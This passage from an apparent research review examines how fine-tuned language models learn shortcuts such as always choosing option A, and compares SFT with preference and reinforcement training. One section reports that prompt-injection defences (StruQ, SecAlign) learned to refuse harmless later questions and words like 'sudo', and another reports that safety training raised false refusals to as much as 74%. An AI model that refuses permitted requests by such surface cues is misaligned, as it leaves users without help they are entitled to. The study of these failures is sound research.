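| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.054 | 0.005 |
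| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.141 | 0.111 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.022 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.093 | 0.220 | 0.143 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.291 | 0.111 |

Both measures rise sharply for several models, so decoupling is real, but they give very different estimates of how common it is. For Qwen2.5 3B, the numeric check gives 0.193 (about 26 of the 135 questions) and the judge gives 0.659 (about 89).

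The numeric check probably misses some cases of decoupling. If the working reaches the correct result and then mentions another number, such as the value of option A, the check compares the wrong number. The judge can recognise such cases, but it may also accept working that has the right approach and a wrong result. The judge's rates are high even for some controls. For Gemma 3 1B after balanced training, it found decoupling on 31% of questions, compared with 6% by the numeric check. Some of these cases may be genuine, because a weak model can fail to match its own result to an option.

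The difference matters for what happened to the model's ability. Suppose Qwen2.5 3B was wrong on about three quarters of the questions, as a model that always chose A would be. According to the judge, the working was right in nearly nine out of ten of those errors, so training left the arithmetic almost intact. According to the numeric check, it was right in only about one in four, and the model may have lost much of its ability. Reading a few dozen of the disputed answers by hand would help to settle the question. (The paper's figures for variation between seeds don't help here. They give this model a spread of 0.020 around an average rate of zero, which is impossible for a rate that can't be negative.)

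A low rate can also have different causes. Qwen2.5 14B rarely chose the wrong letter after reaching the right number, because it mostly did not use the shortcut. Llama 3.2 1B had a similarly low numeric rate, but this may be because such a small model produced little correct working that its letter choices could contradict.

Mishra and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) changed the examples in a prompt so that the answer was always A. The models then wrote reasoning that argued for A. After always-A training, by contrast, the reasoning often remained correct and only the final choice followed the cue, so someone reading it could notice the error.

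### Does the position habit spread?

To test whether the habit was limited to arithmetic, Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with ten each from biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A on 24% to 32% of the questions after balanced training and on 72% to 80% after always-A training. In one run of Qwen2.5 3B, the share of A answers rose from 34% to 82%.

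The researchers treat these results as showing only the direction of the changes, because they used just 50 questions. But 50 questions are enough to detect changes this large. The 95% interval is about 22% to 48% for a score of 34%, and about 69% to 90% for a score of 82%. A smaller change in one of the other models could easily be noise.

They also asked each model to choose between a career earning money by killing people and one earning it through honest work. With the harmful option at A, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose it in 84% of 50 samples after always-A training, compared with 4% for both the base model and the control. When the researchers moved the harmful option to B without changing its wording, the trained model never chose it. It was therefore choosing by position rather than from a preference for violence. Without the reversed order, the 84% result could have meant that training had made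 the model more willing to choose something harmful.

In one sample, the model's output selected the killing option and then included a warning that this was "extremely dangerous and morally reprehensible". The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5 3B, where harmful choices rose from 4% to 26%. Most of the larger models almost never made a harmful choice. All 50 samples for each model came from the same prompt, so they show how consistently the model responded to that prompt but not how it would respond to others.

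### Uneven recovery

The 200 steps of balanced training removed the shortcut from some models but not others. On the arithmetic questions, decoupling in Qwen2.5 3B almost disappeared by both measures. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, it fell by less than half, and the results varied greatly between seeds.

The habit was more persistent on MMLU. Two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions, no improvement on the 72% to 80% before recovery. Two of the Llama 3.2 3B runs chose A on 76% and 72% of the questions, even though the model had looked repaired on the numeric check, where it showed less decoupling than its control. Similarly, on the career question, Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose the harmful option in 70% of samples when that option was at A.

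Longer training might have removed more of the habit. The balanced questions were also all arithmetic, so nothing in that training discouraged the models from choosing A in other subjects. A tester who measured recovery only on arithmetic could easily conclude that the shortcut was gone.

### Position bias in models trained to resist attacks

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model treat the same kind of content differently depending on where it appears. A clear example comes from defences against prompt injection, an attack that places unauthorised instructions in the text a model processes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign. Attacks in the data used to train such defences often come late in the prompt, so a model can learn to reject whatever comes late. (Li and colleagues describe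 both defences as supervised fine-tuning, but SecAlign's developers used preference optimisation, so StruQ is the clearer evidence about SFT.)

The researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and scored the responses separately. These are the results for questions from MMLU.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | First question correct | Second question correct |
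|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

Llama 3 with StruQ almost always answered the first question and refused the second. Its overall refusal rate of 48% would by itself suggest a model that is simply too cautious. The undefended models had no comparable problem, so the second questions were not unusually likely to provoke refusals.

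Li and colleagues also gave Mistral prompts with five questions. With StruQ, the later a question came, the less likely the model was to respond to it, so the effect is not limited to the second question. A stricter test would ask every pair of questions in both orders, so that each question served as its own control.

Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the defence is supposed to do. Li and colleagues assume it should reject harmful instructions and answer harmless ones. But an injected instruction can look harmless, and developers may want a model to ignore any task that appears after the original one. Under that rule, refusing a second question could be correct. Such a refusal is still a serious fault in a general assistant, because users often ask two things at once.

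Other results in the paper are harder to explain as sensible caution. Words common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", raised false refusals by up to 50%, while control words of similar length did not. The defended models also lost up to 40% of their accuracy on topics missing from the defence data, although they may have lost ability rather than learned a shortcut. On some benchmarks, StruQ made Llama 3's answers noticeably shorter, which could also be due to either lost ability or a shortcut.

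### Two cases where reordering did little harm

*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) used SFT to train models to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. One model took the extracted text as input, and another took images of the pages. The researchers then reversed the order of the sections or pages and kept the original decision as the correct label. Keeping the label is reasonable because the decision applied to the whole paper, although a human reviewer might well think less of a paper that began with its conclusion.

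When the researchers trained and tested on reversed papers, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.2% for page images and from 67.0% to 65.7% for text. This shows that reversed papers contain nearly as much usable information as papers in their original order. It provides little evidence about whether models rely on position shortcuts, because a model trained on reversed papers could learn a new position rule for that order.

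The better test is to train on papers in their normal order and reverse only the test papers. On this test, the image model was 66.1% accurate and the text model 64.9%. Guessing would give 50%, because the test sets contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Both models kept about 88% of their above-chance accuracy, so they did not depend on finding certain material near the start. The reversed test used about half as many papers as the normal one, so it is hard to say how much of the two-point loss came from reversing the order.

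These models had little reason to learn a position shortcut, because nobody had planted a position cue and every paper followed roughly the same order. Other shortcuts remain possible. Konan and colleagues found that a simple statistical model predicted the decisions with 61.1% accuracy on one of their data sets, using surface features such as paper length. Reversing the pages doesn't change the length, so the test wouldn't reveal a shortcut based on it. The researchers also trained models with GRPO but reported the reversal test only for the SFT models.

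In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) shuffled the answer options of 3,675 medical questions and compared two Qwen3 14B models, one trained only with SFT and the other with SFT and then GRPO. The GRPO reward also gave credit for mentioning the relevant items from a knowledge graph, a network of medical facts. Shuffling lowered the SFT-only model's accuracy by 1.04 points, from 75.95% to 74.91%, and the other model's by 1.17 points, from 83.62% to 82.45%.

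However, they shuffled only the wrong options and left the correct one in place. If the correct answer was always A, a model that always chose A would score 100% before and after the shuffle. The shuffle would also miss a partial shortcut. The model from the earlier example, which scores 92% when the correct option is at A and 32% when it is elsewhere, would keep both scores because every correct option keeps its letter. To expose that difference, the test would have to move the correct option.

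The test can still detect a model that relies on how the wrong options are arranged. It could also give some evidence of a position preference if the researchers counted changes in the chosen text. If the correct option is at C and the model always picks A, shuffling will usually put a different wrong answer at A. The chosen text then changes, but accuracy doesn't, because both answers are wrong.

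Kansal and Jha conclude that training on their data makes the model follow a verifiable path of reasoning instead of superficial patterns. The small losses are encouraging, but a model with a strong preference for A could also show them. Kansal and Jha also compare their results with losses of 4 to 6 points that another study found for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this comparison is weak because the questions were different.

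### Moving the right option through every position

In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) ran the stronger test on Laya, a small model that scores each option instead of writing an answer. They used 951 questions with three, five or twelve options, and tried every rotation of the shorter lists and six random orders of the twelve-option lists. Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of the questions. Its accuracy was 77.1% when the correct option came first and 67.0% when that option came last.

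They then fine-tuned two copies on the same 2,818 examples, using a loss that combined a reinforcement learning term with supervised training. The flip rate was 7.2% for the copy trained with shuffled options and 11.4% for the copy trained without shuffling. Khan and L attribute the 4.2-point difference to shuffling, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 6.4 points. That interval covers only variation between questions. Across training seeds, the flip rate ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it. Shuffling probably helps, but these ranges overlap, so the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests.

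Khan and L designed their data so that the correct option appeared equally often in every position, yet the copy trained without shuffling still changed its answer on more than a tenth of the questions. Flip rates therefore need careful interpretation, because a model can be sensitive to order even if its fine-tuning data contained no position cue.

To measure the preference for positions separately, the researchers gave the models options with identical descriptions. With twelve options, Laya was 4.9 times as likely to choose its most likely position as its least likely one. The ratio was 2.2 after shuffled training and 1.4 after unshuffled training. Shuffling had therefore reduced flips on real questions but left a stronger position preference than unshuffled training when the content gave no guidance. The most effective repair was to give every option the same starting position and prevent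 the options from influencing one another as the model reads the list. This cut the flip rate to 0.5% and the ratio to 1.2.

These figures may not carry over to larger models that write their answers. On three of the same question sets, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model changed its answer on at most 2.4% of questions. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote and filtered the questions, and the filtering probably removed some difficult ones.

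The study also found that testing more orders exposes more unstable questions. On 270 questions with twelve options, Laya's flip rate was 26.7% with six orders and 35.2% with 24. Two random orders exposed 77% of the unstable three-option questions but only 48% of the unstable twelve-option ones.

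## Do supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning learn the same shortcuts?

All three training methods can produce a model that relies on a cue if the cue is strong enough in the training data. It is much harder to tell whether one method is more prone to this than the others, because most comparisons change several things besides the training method, and the method that looks worse in one experiment often looks better in another.

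### What must a fair comparison match?

To test whether SFT or GRPO is more likely to teach a model to choose A, a researcher should use the same questions and the same base model for both runs. Base models differ in how strongly they favour A and in how many problems they can already solve.

Matching how much information each method gets about the answer is harder. An SFT target may contain a full worked solution or just a letter. DPO adds a worse answer for comparison, while GRPO provides only a score for each answer the model writes. If the SFT targets are single letters and the GRPO model reasons before it answers, the experiment compares reasoning with direct answering as much as it compares the two methods.

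The amount of training matters too. GRPO samples thousands of answers and learns from the failed ones, while SFT may go over a small set of targets many times. Researchers can match the number of sampled answers, the number of training tokens or the number of weight updates, but rarely all three. They should also tune both methods with equal care and repeat each run with several seeds.

Each method also needs its own matched control. If $s$ is the share of test items that the cue decides, the difference between the methods is

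$$D = \left(s_{\text{RL}}^{\text{conf}} - s_{\text{RL}}^{\text{bal}}\right) - \left(s_{\text{SFT}}^{\text{conf}} - s_{\text{SFT}}^{\text{bal}}\right)$$

where "conf" stands for training on confounded data and "bal" for training on balanced data. Suppose $s$ is 0.60 after reinforcement learning on confounded data and 0.55 after SFT on the same data, which looks like a tie. If the balanced controls score 0.05 and 0.25, the confound added 0.55 under reinforcement learning but only 0.30 under SFT, so $D$ is 0.25.

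### Separating the data from the training signal

*Is it RL or Data?* shows how far this matching can go, although it measured accuracy rather than shortcuts. In its task, the model starts from a range of integers, applies several filters and transformations, and reports a result such as the count or the median. Each problem has one correct number, which a program can check exactly.

The supervised method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The base model answered each of 100 prompts 192 times, the verifier discarded the wrong answers, and the model was then trained on the rest by SFT. GRPO used the same base model, prompts and verifier, and also sampled 19,200 answers in total. Neither method used a teacher's solutions.

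GRPO's advantage may come from data selection, since the model learns only from prompts that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. To test this, the experiment included 73 prompts selected because the base model had answered them correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. If data selection explained GRPO's advantage, SFT on these prompts should have recovered much of it.

| Training prompts | Filtered SFT | GRPO |
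|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% |

These are average accuracies over three seeds on 300 test problems, of which the base model solved 67.3%. Curation did not help SFT, and GRPO stayed 8 to 11 points ahead on every set of prompts. Poor tuning of SFT is an unlikely explanation, because SFT had the benefit of a 27-run search for good settings while GRPO used one existing recipe. (On the curated prompts, GRPO also sampled more answers than SFT, but its lead was similar where the numbers matched.)

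The result still doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Three rounds of SFT, each on new samples from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points on the curated prompts. The rest could come from learning from wrong answers, sampling afresh at all 300 steps, or a higher learning rate. The two methods also trained on different data even when their prompts were identical. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept for SFT from the mixed set came from hard prompts, because the base model rarely solved those. Most of GRPO's gain on that set was on hard problems. Keeping an equal number of answers per prompt might narrow the gap.

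GRPO apparently made an existing ability more reliable. Given 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98% of the first 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

### Varying the strength of a planted cue

Shuieh and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and KTO on data with planted cues. They trained Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine data sets, with the cue in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained only one model for each combination, 162 in total, so the study did not measure how much the results vary between seeds.

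| Task | Which method was more accurate? | Change when the cue rose from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | SFT, except when every preferred answer was "no answer" | A large drop in the "no answer" condition, mixed elsewhere |
| Mathematics | DPO and KTO | Little change for most models, sometimes a slight rise |
| Instructions with constraints | No clear winner | A drop in most cases when answers used only three words; very low accuracy throughout on the other two cues |

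On some of the passage questions, SFT scored about 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.30 to 0.34 for DPO and KTO. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference training is more robust in mathematics and that SFT is better when the model has to use a long context.

The table supports a weaker conclusion, because a method that is more accurate at both cue strengths may just be better at the task. In mathematics, SFT was already behind when only 10% of the examples carried the cue. When the cue was that correct results lay between 1 and 5, raising that share to 90% modestly lowered the accuracy of the preference-trained models and in some cases raised that of SFT, so SFT was not the more vulnerable method for this cue, judged by the change in accuracy.

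Measuring accuracy also can't detect several of these cues. A model that had learned the date cue could insert a date into every answer and still be right, and the same is true of cues that were common words, such as "the". To find out which method had taught models the date cue, the researchers would need to count unnecessary dates in the answers. The restricted range is a better test because following it would make most answers to ordinary problems wrong. The small changes in accuracy suggest that models trained with any of the methods didn't follow it very often.

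*Spurious Tool Use* measures cue-following directly and at more cue strengths, but only with GRPO. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. They attached a cue to the factual questions, then tested whether it made the model search the web on mathematics problems by presenting each problem with and without the cue.

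A marker that resembled a web index entry had the strongest effect, raising the search rate on GSM8K problems from 0.9% to 40.1%. The researchers varied the strength of a different cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The table's first column gives the share of cued training examples that were paired with the search tool, so the cue carries no information at 50%.

| Cue strength in training | Rise in searches on DeepMath problems | Rise in searches on GSM8K problems |
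|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

Models trained without any cue showed differences of up to about 2 points, so the last three rows are consistent with no effect. The difference drops sharply between 80% and 70%, but each row comes from a single training run, and another cue or a longer run could move the threshold.

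A strong cue was not enough by itself to produce a shortcut. When the researchers attached code-like cues to the mathematics problems, the agent did not learn to call Python on factual questions. They argue that a cue can trigger only a tool that the agent has learned to use well. During training, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed at 45% to 50% on mathematics.

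They then swapped the cues to test whether their meaning mattered. Code-like cues on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, far less than most of the search-like cues had. Search-like cues on the mathematics problems had no clear effect on Python use. So an association seems to form most easily when the cue already suggests the tool. The evidence about competence is weaker, because search and Python differ in many ways besides how well the agent learned them. A better test would be to train the same agent on mathematics past 30 steps, until it improved.

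The researchers kept the same questions but subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a separate language model judged unnecessary, and the shortcut of searching unnecessarily almost disappeared. A reward for the final answer alone often doesn't penalize unnecessary searches, because an agent can search, ignore the result and still answer correctly.

It is unclear whether SFT has a similar threshold. In Matton and colleagues' experiment, SFT models still relied noticeably on a cue with a 75-to-25 split. SFT may pick up weaker cues because its loss is lowest when the model matches the probabilities in the data, and even a weak cue shifts those probabilities. A reward for correct answers favours a weak cue only if the cue changes which action works best. But the two experiments used different tasks and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

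### Shortcuts in existing training data

Shortcuts also arise in data sets that nobody deliberately confounded. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, examined eight data sets for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. They asked a language model to propose simple rules for answering the questions and flagged any rule that beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether features such as the length of an option predicted the right answer.

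Four of the eight data sets had shortcuts. The worst was Hi-ToM, which contains questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A model can answer about 95% of the questions correctly by giving the object's location when the outermost character (here Nathan) left the scene.

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM, one of the flagged data sets, and tested them on both that set and Hi-ToM. They also trained models on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcut. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

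| Model and training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM, after ExploreToM training | OpenToM, after OpenToM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, no further training | 49.5 | 38.5 | 40.6 |
| 3B, SFT | 96.4 | 32.5 | 77.4 |
| 3B, GRPO with reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 | 83.0 |
| 3B, GRPO without reasoning | 95.8 | 32.0 | 60.1 |
| 7B, no further training | 62.0 | 43.6 | 46.4 |
| 7B, SFT | 95.8 | 34.2 | 83.1 |
| 7B, GRPO with reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 | 89.1 |
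| 7B, GRPO without reasoning | 96.1 | 34.0 | 78.7 |

Reinforcement learning did not protect models trained on the shortcut-prone data. All six trained models scored above 93% on ExploreToM, and all six did worse on Hi-ToM than before training. The shortcut probably hid the differences between the methods, because each method could get close to full marks with it. Zhong and colleagues point out that the 7B model's ranking of the methods on ExploreToM is the exact reverse of its ranking on OpenToM, but the reversal rests on differences of less than two points, and the 3B models don't reproduce it exactly.

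A model could do very well on the second test, Hi-ToM, by using Hi-ToM's own shortcut, so the scores don't directly measure reasoning about beliefs. The drop from the untrained model's score still suggests that training on ExploreToM did some harm. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the data must be responsible because the training methods failed in similar ways, but they would need a version of ExploreToM without the shortcut to separate that explanation from others.

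On OpenToM, GRPO's advantage over SFT depended on written reasoning. GRPO with reasoning beat SFT by about 6 points at both 3B and 7B, but the SFT models gave only the final answer. When GRPO models also answered directly, they did worse than SFT, by 4 points at 7B and 17 points at 3B. The comparison did not include SFT on targets with reasoning, so the advantage could come from reasoning, from reinforcement learning or from the combination, which is the explanation Zhong and colleagues prefer.

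In safety training, the ranking of methods changes with model size. Liu and colleagues mainly compared SFT with GRPO, and their baselines also included PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. They gave models harmful requests with and without the usual chat template and counted safe responses. The template gap is the difference between the two safe-response rates in percentage points, averaged over three sets of requests. They also counted refusals of harmless requests.

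| Starting model | Template gap: before | SFT | GRPO | False refusals: before | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.2 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 1.7% | 48.7% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −1.3 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 3.0% | 45.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 13.5 | 12.3% | 43.0% | 34.0% |

SFT made the 7B model more dependent on the template than GRPO did, but GRPO had the larger effect on the 14B model. Most of this reversal comes from one set of requests, StrongReject. On WildChat, a set of real conversations, the gaps for the two methods were within 3 points of each other on every model. Qwen3-4B already depended on the template before this training, so its final gap is weak evidence about the effect of either method. Liu and colleagues also drew the harmful requests for SFT and for reinforcement learning from different collections, so it would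 be hard to attribute any difference to the method even if the ranking were stable.

Their attempts to remove the shortcuts are more informative. One repair added harmless requests that contained sensitive words, so that the words no longer predicted refusal. Another blocked the model's attention to the template during part of the training and rewarded it for giving the same safe response. On the 7B model, Liu and colleagues tried each repair alone:

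| Repair | Template gap: SFT | Template gap: GRPO | False refusals: SFT | False refusals: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 6.5 | 48.7% | 74.3% |
| Harmless requests only | 14.4 | 12.9 | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| Blocked template only | 4.8 | 2.6 | 48.0% | 70.0% |

Under both methods, each repair worked on the cue it targeted but hardly helped with the other cue. With the harmless requests alone, the template gap grew, and under GRPO it doubled. This is the best evidence in these experiments that SFT and reinforcement learning taught the model the same two shortcuts, although it comes from a single model.

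### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks that included the card game described earlier. According to Lin and colleagues, it found that models trained with SFT did well on the training task but often failed when the instructions or images changed, while models trained with reinforcement learning after SFT did better under those changes.

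Lin and colleagues traced SFT's failure in that game to card values that never varied in training, and they found the same problem in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In training, the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts replaced these with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols, and SFT models trained only on answers solved none of the puzzles.

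To repair this, Lin and colleagues gave the commands random names in each training example and stated the names in the prompt. In the card game, they varied the values of the jack, queen and king. They also tried SFT targets with written reasoning. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, arbitrary symbols | Card game, face cards worth 10 | Card game, face cards worth 5 |
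|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 61% | 23% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 78% | 71% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 22% | 95% | 90% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 90% | 55% | 93% | 80% |

The first two rows used the same loss, and varying the prompts alone raised success with the new symbols from 0% to 84%. This shows that SFT can learn to read changing instructions.

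Even with varied prompts, SFT on answers alone succeeded only about 10% of the time when the face cards were worth 12, a number outside the range seen in training. Adding reasoning raised this to 90%.

However, the table doesn't show that SFT and reinforcement learning generalise equally well from the same data. The written reasoning used for SFT came from the successful answers of a Qwen3-8B model that reinforcement learning had already improved on the same tasks. GRPO also began with ten steps of SFT on this reasoning, because the base models struggled to earn any reward without it. No GRPO run is labelled as having varied prompts.

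The fairest comparison in the table is between SFT with reasoning and GRPO, both without the varied prompts. GRPO did better with the arbitrary symbols (55% against 22%), but SFT did better with the changed card values (90% against 80%). The Llama results are inconclusive, since after GRPO the model solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles and so had little skill to transfer. On games with five cards instead of four, though, GRPO gave Llama the best result of any method, 37% compared with 23% for the best SFT model. Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their average score on these same tests, which probably makes all the figures somewhat too high.

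Other researchers attribute the reported advantage of reinforcement learning to how little it changes the model. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so the trained model may stay closer to the base model and keep more of its ability to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues tested this idea by adding a penalty to SFT for moving away from the base model. The penalty improved performance when the instructions changed, but less than varied prompts did, and it could slightly lower scores on the original task.

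### The Oracle Performance Gap

Another apparent difference between the methods comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They trained one model on a benchmark's training questions and another, the "oracle", directly on its test questions, then gave both the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is the difference as a share of the oracle's score:

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test-trained}} - P_{\text{train-trained}}}{P_{\text{test-trained}}}$$

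Here each $P$ is accuracy on the test questions. On the MATH benchmark, a Qwen2.5-7B model scored 74.8% after GRPO on the training questions and 74.4% after GRPO on the test questions, a gap of −0.5%. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap after GRPO ranged from −5.1% to 1.5%. After SFT with written reasoning, it ranged from 4.7% to 36% on the three benchmarks reported.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the small gap that the benchmarks are too easy for reinforcement learning, not that it generalises almost perfectly. There are good reasons to agree that a small gap isn't evidence of robust learning. If the training and test questions share a confound, such as the correct answer always being A, both models can score 100% with the shortcut, and the gap is zero.

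The gap will also be small if training changes little. The untrained 3B model scored 62.2% on MATH, and the two GRPO models scored 64.2% and 64.4%. A small training effect can't be the whole explanation, because on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, the 3B model rose from 55.0% to 68.0% when trained on the training questions and to 68.6% when trained on the test questions.

Reinforcement learning may also make a poor oracle. SFT on the test questions shows the model the answers, which it can memorise, but with GRPO the model has to produce a right answer itself before it is rewarded, so access to the test questions helps less. The large gaps after SFT are also hard to interpret. The 7B model trained by SFT on the MATH test questions scored 64.2%, down from 68.8% before any of this training. Since SFT left the model worse off even on the questions it trained on, it must have done some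 general damage, and the gap reflects both that damage and poor generalisation.

Chen and colleagues found more direct signs of fragility when they replaced a mathematical rule in some of the problems with an invented one. In one example, the new rule put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, but the model used the ordinary order. The accuracy of the GRPO models fell from 74.8% to 41.2% at 7B and from 64.2% to 36.0% at 3B. These models had the tiny gaps described above, so a model with a small gap can still fail when the instructions change. But the habit of using the ordinary rules probably came from pretraining, and showing whether GRPO strengthened it would require the base model's score on the altered problems.

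In another test, a model trained on 2,000 very similar problems beat the base model by 17.5 points on the most similar test problems and fell 2.5 points behind on the least similar. Each test set had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems, but the gain is large enough to be convincing.

### Which differences survive matched conditions?

*Is it RL or Data?* matched its training methods more closely than the other comparisons did, and GRPO was still more accurate than filtered SFT on one artificial task with one base model. It is uncertain whether this lead extends to harder problems, because GRPO's longer answers often hit the length limit there. The result also doesn't show whether either method is more likely to make a model rely on a cue.

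The training methods can't be ranked consistently by how much they rely on shortcuts. The claim that SFT models can't follow changed instructions is false when their training prompts vary, and the template gap reverses between two sizes of the same model family. The benefit of written reasoning is more consistent. Lin and colleagues found that it improved SFT results on changed or unfamiliar problems, and Zhong and colleagues found that it improved accuracy within GRPO. A comparison in which only one method uses written reasoning will therefore tend to favour that method.

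The always-A questions would suit a matched comparison of SFT and GRPO. The base model could answer each question many times, showing its working, and SFT could train on the answers that the verifier accepted. Every accepted answer would end in A, so both methods would push the model towards A. GRPO would also lower the probability of the other letters, but its signal would vanish once every answer in a group was A, whereas SFT would keep raising the probability of A throughout training. It isn't clear which method would produce the stronger habit. If the base model solved most of the problems, the accepted answers would also contain mostly correct working, which might help SFT preserve the arithmetic. Balanced controls for both methods and several seeds would make the difference $D$ measurable. Running SFT on answers accepted by the lenient verifier in Helff and colleagues' train-sorting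 task would extend the comparison to a shortcut that comes from the reward.

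## What does a failure shared across training methods indicate?

Suppose an SFT model and a GRPO model, both trained on the always-A questions, keep choosing A after a tester shuffles the options. The difference in method can't explain a failure that both models show, but the questions aren't necessarily the cause, because the two models usually have more in common than their training data. They may share a base model, one may have started as a copy of the other, and the tester scores both on the same items. Zhong and colleagues attributed a failure in their theory-of-mind models to the training data because both methods produced it.

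### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Confounded data | Both models give the cue's answer on conflict items, and matched controls rarely do |
| A tendency of the base model | Models trained on balanced data fail in the same way, and models built on a different base model don't |
| Reinforcement learning that started from the SFT checkpoint | The SFT checkpoint already fails, and reinforcement learning from the base model doesn't produce the failure |
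| A task beyond the models' ability | The models also fail when the cue is absent, do better on easier versions, and give wrong answers that don't follow the cue |
| A faulty test | The answer key also marks careful people wrong on the same items |

Developers often run SFT first and then continue with reinforcement learning from that checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), so the final model can retain a shortcut that reinforcement learning alone would not have produced. For example, Lin and colleagues' GRPO runs began with ten steps of SFT. Many researchers also start from a released "Instruct" model, which has already gone through SFT on data they did not choose.

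A faulty test can make good models appear to share a weakness. For example, Wang and colleagues' sentence swap includes mislabelled neutral pairs. Every model that reads such a pair correctly makes the same "error", so better models would share more of these errors.

Several causes can also combine to produce the failure. In Matton and colleagues' mathematics task, the base model already tended to agree with the user, and training on confounded data preserved that tendency. A shared verifier can also be responsible. If the lenient verifier from Helff and colleagues' train-sorting task had also selected the SFT targets, both methods would have received the same bad examples.

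### How many errors do the models share?

Two models with the same accuracy may fail on different items, so the tester should first check that they share the failure. Suppose each model misses 60 of 200 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect $200 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 18$ shared errors, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the models miss 50 of the same items, chance is not a plausible explanation.

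A common way to summarise the overlap is error consistency, which applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, to whether each model was right or wrong on each item:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the example, both are wrong on 50 items and both are right on 130, so $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.90$. With $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, kappa is about 0.76. A kappa of 0 would mean that the models agree no more often than expected by chance.

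However, differences in item difficulty could produce this result without any shortcut. Suppose 50 of the items are too hard for either model, and each model also makes 10 independent errors on the other 150. Each model then misses 60 items, and they share about 50.7 errors on average. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, makes the same point algebraically by showing that kappa is a rescaled covariance, so a high value means that the same items are hard for both models, for whatever reason.

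The independence baseline is therefore easy to exceed. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) uses a baseline of about 45 shared errors on 4,264 items. A much higher count would rule out independent errors, but a few hundred hard questions alone could produce one.

Kappa also depends on how accurate the models are, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains. Suppose that on a 200-item test the SFT model misses 60 items and the GRPO model misses 20 of those same 60. The SFT model shares every GRPO error, yet kappa is only about 0.41. If only one model made errors, kappa would be zero. A tester who compares models of different accuracy should also report the raw error counts.

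### Do the models give the same wrong answer?

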